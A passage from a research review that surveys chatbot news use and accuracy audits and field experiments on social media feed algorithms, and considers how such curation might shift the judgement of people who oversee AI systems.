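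Trust in news from chatbots varies just as much, from 17% among people who don't use chatbots to 44% among those who do. In the lock-in model, greater trust in a chatbot makes it harder for people to correct a shared mistake, but a survey answer about trust can't be converted into the model's λ₂. People who trust a chatbot may still check what it tells them. Chatbot users are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click through to verify a story or find out about its source. But a third of chatbot users ask the chatbot itself whether a news source is reliable.

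These figures cover only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the AI summaries above search results, which Google switches off for some breaking news but shows for more general questions about the same events. That may be why other surveys find much higher use. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a figure from the regulator Ofcom that is five times the Reuters Institute's 4% for the UK. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them. These users make up about a fifth of all US adults, but not all of them are looking for news.

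### What the surveys imply about overseers

These surveys describe voters more directly than other overseers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Fewer people ask a chatbot how to vote. According to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, nearly 5% of UK voters had done so before a round of local elections, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to before the October 2025 parliamentary election.

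Weekly use of chatbots for news is harder to estimate for paid raters, expert reviewers, legislators and civil servants, because a national sample of 2,000 adults contains few of them and the published averages do not separate them out. If raters are mostly young, their rate may be closer to 17% than to 10%. Officials who follow the news closely may resemble the heaviest news consumers, at 18%, or, if they work in London, the British public, at 4%. A range of 4% to 20% would cover these cases, but it is extrapolated from figures for the public and could be wrong for any particular group.

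It also covers only news. Suppose a civil servant has a chatbot condense a 90-page consultation response on AI safety and reads only the summary. She would probably not mention this in a survey about news, yet the summary could affect her judgement of AI more than a month of headlines. General use of AI is much more common than its use for news. In an earlier survey of six countries, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These figures don't measure how much of that use is officials or raters reading summaries at work, which may matter more for oversight than the news figures do.

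### Accuracy of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a joint audit of AI news answers in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (ASIS International, *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*). Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

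The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and developers have since replaced the tested models.

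The audit did not grade other media by the same standard, so it cannot show whether a person would be better informed by reading something else. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes that comparison. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The first question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the second assumed that the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

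In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which also supplied AI summaries. An AI answer counted as a successful debunking if it began with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, analysed the story or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

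To compare AI with search, NPR counted only complete failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared. The test favored search engines because one good link was enough, even though a user might have clicked another, and this makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. It also favored chatbots because a challenge anywhere in the answer was enough. Meta AI wrongly told the researchers that a French magazine had reported a story about Ukrainian soldiers, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph, where a hurried reader could easily miss them.

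So an overseer who switches from a page of search results to a chatbot may make fewer errors on questions like these, while one who relies on an AI summary instead may make more. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context and links. NewsGuard deliberately chooses hard questions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it uses leading prompts, and prompts imitating people who want to spread falsehoods, to test systems where the stakes are highest. Its failure rates are therefore probably higher than those a typical user encounters.

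Chatbots' failure rates also change quickly and depend on the topic. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported in August 2026 that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The fall from 35% to 24% does not show that chatbots improved, because the later audit covered only one country's claims and counted refusals as failures.

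### Sources and political slant

A chatbot can get the facts right and still use slanted sources. Two NewsGuard analysts described an audit of this in Politico in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. They chose 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that these sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one mentioned that a site was partisan. The share of answers citing the sites ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only about 24 answers, so a single answer changes its share by about 4 percentage points.

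Because the questions came from the sites' own coverage, the 48.2% rate doesn't apply to political questions in general. Citing a site also doesn't mean repeating its slant, and most of the answers that cited one had other sources too. The political split is more informative, with left-leaning sites cited in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought the left-leaning sites' more frequent posting might explain the gap. If so, whoever publishes most can tilt several companies' chatbots in the same direction without any developer intending it. Overseers who consult several chatbots to avoid relying on one could then still share an error.

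Other audits have examined the political lean of chatbots' answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) covers one in which researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis that also found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, but it found arguments from both sides in Gemini's answers.

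The researchers covered by The Star also found that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT. For comparison, AI answers in the propaganda test cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so switching to a search engine might not have reduced a reader's exposure to such sites.

### Answers to voters' questions

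Voting rules have clear right answers, which makes errors easier to identify. In a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the Dewey Square Group asked seven AI tools real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October 2026 answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter about, for example, a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when McQue reported them for NPR.

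A second audit came to a similar overall figure. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 6% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate, 6% were outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Harder tasks produced more failures. Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county, more than 3,000 guides in all. The chatbots left out the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Errors often came from web pages that appeared to be written with AI. A voter who checked such an answer against the page it cited would find the same mistake and might take it for independent confirmation.

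### From exposure to belief

Exposure and error rates alone are not enough to estimate how many people get news answers with major accuracy problems from chatbots. The estimate also depends heavily on how many questions people ask and what they ask about, which the Reuters Institute's weekly figures do not record. Of 1,000 people, about 100 use a chatbot for news in a given week. If each asks one question and 20% of answers have a major accuracy problem, as in the broadcasters' audit, about 20 people receive such an answer. If each asks five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the number rises to about 67 people.

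Even the starting figure of 100 depends on memory, and people forget what they have read. They may also report checking sources more often than they do. Someone who reads an AI summary above her search results may remember only that she looked something up. Facebook users can usually say that they saw news there, but they cannot see which stories the ranking left out.

Audits have a similar limitation, because testers' questions may differ from those of real users and the answers may depend on who asks. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, by Hsu, describes a research team that was still developing statistical methods for such data and thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. The audits also concentrate on elections, propaganda and general news, and offer little evidence on how a chatbot answers questions about its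 developer or its own faults, which matters most when its users also oversee it.

A wrong answer from a chatbot does not always leave the reader with a false belief. A voter who reads the wrong registration deadline may check the official website, or may already have registered. An official may dismiss a false claim about a chatbot because it contradicts a report she read last week. Conversely, a reader could form a mistaken belief from an answer in which every sentence would pass a fact-check. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

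## Field experiments that change social media feeds

Field experiments can test how curation affects what people see, and how that affects what they believe or consider important. Researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers, leave the other volunteers' feeds alone and survey both groups afterwards. The main experiments are about party politics, and none had people judge an AI system.

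### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known null result comes from an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first, for three months, while the other participants kept the ranked feed. The experiment was part of a partnership between Meta, which owns both platforms, and outside academics. The team recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020 and asked them to complete five surveys and share data on their activity (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In a sister experiment on Facebook, only 1.3% of those who saw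 such an invitation agreed to take part.

The chronological feed changed how long people spent on the platforms and what they saw there a good deal. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day on the platforms than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised political content from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%, and content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%. It reduced uncivil posts from 3.2% to about 1.8%.

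Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments in 2020 had the same result. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the political news people saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but did not shift their opinions. In another experiment, the team reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no effect on any of eight attitude measures. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

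The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why changing the algorithm had so little effect. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for many years, and people have other sources of information. Iyer adds that the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and passed on. Some participants with chronological feeds also spent the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, where they may have been exposed to more algorithmic curation.

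All these experiments took something away from people who were used to it, so they could not show what happens when a ranked feed is new to someone.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers could test the effects of turning X's feed algorithm both on and off, because in 2023 users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts they did not follow, moved some posts up and hid others. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited US users who were on X at least several times a month. They did this through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. At the start, 76% of the sample used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

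The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, for seven weeks on average. This let them measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, by comparing people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and kept it. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

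The survey asked participants to rank policy areas by priority and to give their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues combined these answers into an index of attitudes to policy and current news. In the first four rows of the table, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
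|---|---|---|
| Index of policy and news attitudes | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |

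The 0.12 SD effect has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

Agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points, from 37.8% to 42.5% (95% CI 0.7 to 8.7). Each person could score only 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so the rise is equivalent to about 14 people in 100 each moving up one step. Among the seven-week feed experiments and their predecessors, this result comes closest to agenda-setting, because it concerns which issues people put first. It could also reflect persuasion, since someone who has come to agree with conservatives about immigration may rank the issue higher as a result.

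Other answers moved by similar amounts. The share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%, and people became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

Leaving the algorithmic feed did not clearly reverse these effects. The P value for the index implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 SD shift in the other group, but not a small one.

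### From ranked posts to followed accounts

To find out how the algorithm changed the feeds, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. A language model, Llama 3, then labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account that posted it. Several hundred people took part, providing about 268,500 posts for each kind of feed.

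Most notably, the algorithmic feed replaced posts from news organisations with posts from activists and entertainers. News organisations' share of posts fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic feed, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27% and entertainment accounts' share from 42% to 52%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still more common, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

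Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Those who switched also followed more conservative activists, but they did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets.

A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so following new accounts changes it too. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the group that had switched to the algorithm than in the group that had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

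This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts it led them to, and they still see those accounts' posts, now in date order. The data support this explanation, because among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, those who left it followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed. But the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the 3.7 percentage point difference amounts to about ten people. They also didn't switch anyone on and then off again, so they inferred that the effect persists by comparing different people.

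### Whether following an account changes opinions

The explanation also requires that the accounts people follow can influence their opinions. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in an experiment on video creators, *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some of them to follow five creators who matched their interests. One group got progressive creators who were mostly political. Another got progressive creators who mostly made videos on subjects such as food or fashion, with an occasional one on policy. A placebo group got creators who almost never mentioned politics, and a control group got no recommendations.

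Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators. They watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, or about 55 to 75 in all. Around election time, the groups with progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of the placebo group. In January 2025, the share of their donations that went to liberal rather than conservative causes was about 10 percentage points higher than in both the placebo and control groups. The donations are valuable evidence because they show a change in behaviour and came after the incentives had ended. Voting and other political participation did not change.

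Creators who seldom discussed politics shifted participants' policy views about as much as political creators did. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. An account may therefore influence the policy views of people who followed it for something else, such as recipes.

The placebo group moved in a conservative direction, which accounts for part of the 0.1 SD gap. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes increased overall social media use by about 10% at a time when right-leaning content was doing well on the platforms. They did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, spending more time with a slanted feed can shift people's opinions regardless of what they opened the app to see.

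The experiment supports one step of Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, but under unusual conditions. The researchers chose the creators and paid participants for their attention. Chmel and colleagues suggest that people who find an account themselves may be more attached to it, but those people may also agree with it already, which would leave less room for their views to change.

### Who moved, and who had chosen which feed

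The positive result on X comes from the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, and the null result for switching the algorithm off comes from the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to switch or stay, so each estimate is sound for the kind of person in that group. But their starting feeds were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups may help explain why switching on and switching off gave different results.

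People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than those on the algorithmic feed, more often had a college education (63% against 56%) and more often used X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match more closely on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. For example, people who like to control what they see may react more strongly when an algorithm starts choosing for them.

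The experiment also probably didn't capture anyone's first exposure to the algorithmic feed. That feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If a short exposure had a permanent effect, these users should already have experienced it and should have changed less when they returned to the algorithmic feed. Perhaps their earlier exposure was too brief, or the algorithm had changed since.

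The effect appeared among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers treat this as suggestive because the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. If party affiliation was similar across the two starting feeds, only about 650 Republicans and Independents started on the chronological feed, and they were divided between two assigned feeds. The pattern is plausible, since people tend to accept messages that suit their existing outlook. If it is real, the average effect of 0.12 SD combines a larger shift among Republicans and Independents with almost none among Democrats.

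Participants knew which feed they were using, but not what the researchers expected to find. The experiment also tested only one platform, X, and only in the summer of 2023. X has since replaced its ranking system with one built on Grok's architecture, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the new system.

### Re-ranking posts by what they say

Switching users to a chronological feed is an imprecise test because it changes many things at once. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility, and these two changes could have had opposite effects. A browser extension allows a more precise test because it can intercept a feed before it reaches the user's screen and move only certain posts.

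*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four features counted as polarising and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. Feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

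The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer polarising posts raised the average by 2.1 points (95% CI 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 points (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small. The effects go in opposite directions, which is some evidence that the posts caused them. The version published in Science in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties.

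Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The posts also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these effects were no longer significant in the survey afterwards. The researchers did not check whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond the following day.

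A much longer experiment suggests that such effects are small but can be sustained. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. They analysed 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own ranking. The rest got one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

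- One moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- A second did the same and also moved insults, moral outrage and similar content down.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
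- The fifth added posts from 95 reliable news organisations across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. All five estimates showed a reduction, but only those for the second ranking (0.042 SD) and the added news (0.044 SD) were statistically significant on their own. People did not become better informed about the news, even when the extension added news to their feeds. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

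An effect of 0.027 SD moves the middle person to about the 51st percentile. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The polarisation result is more credible than that figure suggests, because it agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' finding and with an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news from the other side. Dropout is also a concern because only 3,739 people completed the last survey, but dropout rates were similar across the rankings.

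The true effect of these rankings could be larger. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also left everyone else's feed unchanged, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently.

### How the null and positive results fit together

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
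| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | The same, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological feed replaced by a ranked one | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Polarising posts moved down or added | 1 week | About 2 points in warmth towards the other party |
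| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 5 months | 0.027 SD less affective polarisation |
| Chmel and colleagues | Five new creators to follow | 4½ months | About 0.1 SD more liberal on policy |

The Meta and X experiments are consistent with each other. Both took people off a ranked feed and found no effect on political opinions, but only the X experiment also put people onto one. If Facebook's ranking had influenced people's opinions years earlier and the accounts they followed had sustained that influence, a chronological feed in 2020 would have come too late to undo it. The Meta results are equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that Facebook's ranking never had much effect on political opinions. Switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who have not been using it would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has reported such a test.

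In the re-ranking experiments, Piccardi and colleagues demoted polarising posts and users' feelings changed, which seems to conflict with the idea that taking content away has no effect. However, their extension demoted these posts whoever had written them, including accounts the user already followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place. Both results make sense if opinions depend on the content that reaches people and follows are one of the main ways it reaches them.

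The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's priorities and views on current events, but none in partisanship or affective polarisation, which tend to be more stable. Polarisation measures can also miss a shift that both parties share. If Democrats and Republicans both become 3 points more hostile to a law on AI, the distance between them stays the same. This kind of shared error matters most in a panel of overseers, so a null result for polarisation offers limited reassurance about it.

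An experiment that detects no effect may still have missed a small one. The interval for the effect of switching off X's algorithm would easily include an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found with a larger sample and a longer experiment.

Researchers have not established whether the asymmetry on X comes from the accounts people followed or from the kind of person who had chosen each feed. They could find out by assigning new users to a feed at random, switching half of them after a few months, and removing the newly followed accounts for some of those who switch. Outsiders cannot do this on most platforms. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that independent researchers have had to rely on workarounds such as browser extensions or on rare partnerships with the companies. They propose using open platforms such as Bluesky,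 where outsiders can build and run their own recommendation systems.

Effects on whole networks are also unknown, because each experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people among millions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a model in which a chronological feed consistently makes a debate less segregated, but the change is visible only at the level of the whole system. If real networks behave this way, surveys of individuals in a small experiment could miss the effect.

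### What the results imply for overseers

None of these studies chose participants for their role in overseeing AI. The participants were American social media users who had agreed to take part in research. They resemble voters more than they resemble other overseers, though Gauthier and colleagues' sample was relatively well educated and leaned Democratic. Paid raters in other countries, expert reviewers and civil servants may react differently. If anything, the people on X whose views shifted looked slightly more like officials than the others did, since they were better educated and more interested in hard news. This gives no support to the idea that well-informed people are immune to these effects.

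These outcomes are also only indirectly related to oversight. A rater who has spent seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed may view Zelensky a little less favourably, and might then rate a chatbot's critical answer about him as fairer than she would have before. No one has tested whether opinion changes of this size affect ratings, and opinions about AI could be easier or harder to change than opinions about Trump.

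The result on priorities could matter for public decisions about AI even if a feed contains nothing about AI. Legislators and voters have limited attention, so when inflation, immigration and crime move up their lists, other issues move down. Whether AI is one of them depends on where it ranked before, and the published findings do not include a separate result for it.

The asymmetry also complicates the choice of a baseline for contamination. Suppose an official has used X's algorithmic feed for two years. If the baseline is seven weeks on a chronological feed from now on, the experiment suggests that her contamination is close to zero, because switching would hardly change her answers. If the baseline is the chronological feed she could have kept all along, her contamination may be around 0.12 SD or more. A low first figure means her employer would gain little by changing her feed now,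 but it is no evidence that the second figure, which measures how far her judgement has already moved, is also low.

For the same reason, a short break from ranked feeds before an important review would probably not restore an overseer's earlier views. Letting users control their own feeds, a proposed safeguard, may also help long-standing users less than new ones, unless the long-standing users also reconsider which accounts they follow.

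## Experiments on which issues people notice and rank as important

Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people onto X's algorithmic feed changed both their policy priorities and some of their opinions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of salience from those of persuasion. This distinction matters for oversight because a shift in salience can change an overseer's judgement without changing any of their beliefs about the facts. Fact-checking the overseer's reasons might therefore reveal nothing wrong.

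### Why coverage and concern rise together

American researchers who studied propaganda in the 1940s found that people's opinions were harder to change than they had expected. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested that the press had more influence over what people thought about than over what they thought. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the campaign coverage in the media those voters used. The voters mostly named the problems that got the most coverage. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 and called the effect agenda-setting.

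Later studies have also found strong correlations. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, describes a study that compared US news with Gallup polls from 2007 to 2011. The researchers looked at which issues tended to be prominent together in the news and in the polls. The yearly correlation between the two ranged from 0.65 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. They also made nine comparisons over time to test whether coverage predicted later public concern better than concern predicted later coverage. Six pointed to influence from the media to the public, two to the reverse, and one to influence in both directions.

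Such figures probably overstate how much coverage causes concern. If petrol prices double, newspapers will write about petrol and drivers will worry about it, so coverage and concern would match even if no driver read a newspaper. Readers' interests also influence coverage because, as Anand, King and colleagues (2025) point out in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, news outlets are businesses that try to publish what existing and potential readers want. Comparing outlets does not always help, because rivals often cover the same things. In one case in the review, pro-government and opposition media linked issues in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.96.

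Averages over many people can also hide how weakly each person's concerns match media coverage. *Who Is Affecting Who* compared the issues that professional media covered on Twitter with those that 72,344 individual users posted about. The correlation averaged only 0.20 across users. Individual correlations were significantly positive for 30% of users and negative for 18%.

A further problem, Bartels (1993) warns in *Messages received*, is that people's reports of what they read or watch can be biased in ways that produce false correlations with their opinions. He considered laboratory experiments the most convincing evidence of media effects then available, but doubted that they represented ordinary life well.

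### Edited television news

In the best-known of those laboratory experiments, reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited the evening news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch newscasts in small groups at Yale over four days. The participants thought they were watching the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had replaced some stories in the middle with real ones from an archive. In the first experiment, one group saw four stories about weaknesses in US defence, 18 minutes in all, while a control group saw nothing about defence. In the second, each of three groups saw extra stories on one issue (defence, pollution or inflation) and none on the other two.

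Participants answered the same four questions about each of eight national problems on the day before the first broadcast and again on the day after the last. The questions covered how important the problem was, whether the government should do more about it, how much participants cared about it and how often they talked about it. The answers gave each problem a score from 4 to 20. The table shows how far the later scores were above or below what the earlier ones predicted.

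| Problem | Viewers who saw extra stories on it | Viewers who saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

The effects on defence and pollution were statistically significant. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second among the eight problems for those who saw the stories. In the second, defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second. Inflation had little room to rise, since participants already scored it 18.5 out of 20 on average.

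Iyengar and colleagues also tested priming, in which people use a salient issue to judge something else. They asked participants to rate Jimmy Carter's record on each problem and his overall performance as president. In the second experiment, the correlation between his defence rating and his overall rating was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. The corresponding correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. Participants' overall ratings of Carter thus seemed to depend more on how they rated his record on whichever problem they had seen in the news.

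Each group had only 13 to 15 people. A rough calculation suggests that only one of the three increases in correlation, the one for defence, is too large to attribute easily to chance. Effects that reach significance in such small experiments also tend to be overestimates. In the first experiment, a difference between the groups had to be at least about 0.65 SD of the change scores to be significant, so an effect as small as the 0.11 SD shift in policy priorities on X would not have reached significance unless chance had inflated it. The researchers also assigned whole viewing sessions to a broadcast, and the responses of people who watch and chat together are not fully independent.

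The experiments also did not completely isolate salience. The inserted stories argued that American forces were weak and that pollution was dangerous, so viewers may have learned something that justified more concern. However, viewers who remembered more of the stories did not become more concerned than those who remembered less, which counts against this explanation. Viewers who mentally argued with the stories changed least, and they tended to know more about politics. This is mildly reassuring for overseers, since an expert reviewer may resist coverage of her own field better than a member of the public would. But an expert in radiology may know little about how chatbots affect teenagers.

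The effects were still present a day after the last broadcast, and the researchers did not measure them after that. They argued that a day was long enough to matter because the news airs every evening. A feed that someone checks every hour leaves even less time for an effect to fade.

### Facts learned without a change of attitude

Anand and colleagues ran four experiments with the German news site Focus Online, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, with 3,251 to 4,296 participants in each. Participants saw either a true or a false version of the news, presented either as the site's own reporting or as sponsored content. The version they saw had a large effect on their factual beliefs, such as whether crime was falling, but almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. False sponsored content misled people nearly as much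 as false news presented as the site's own reporting.

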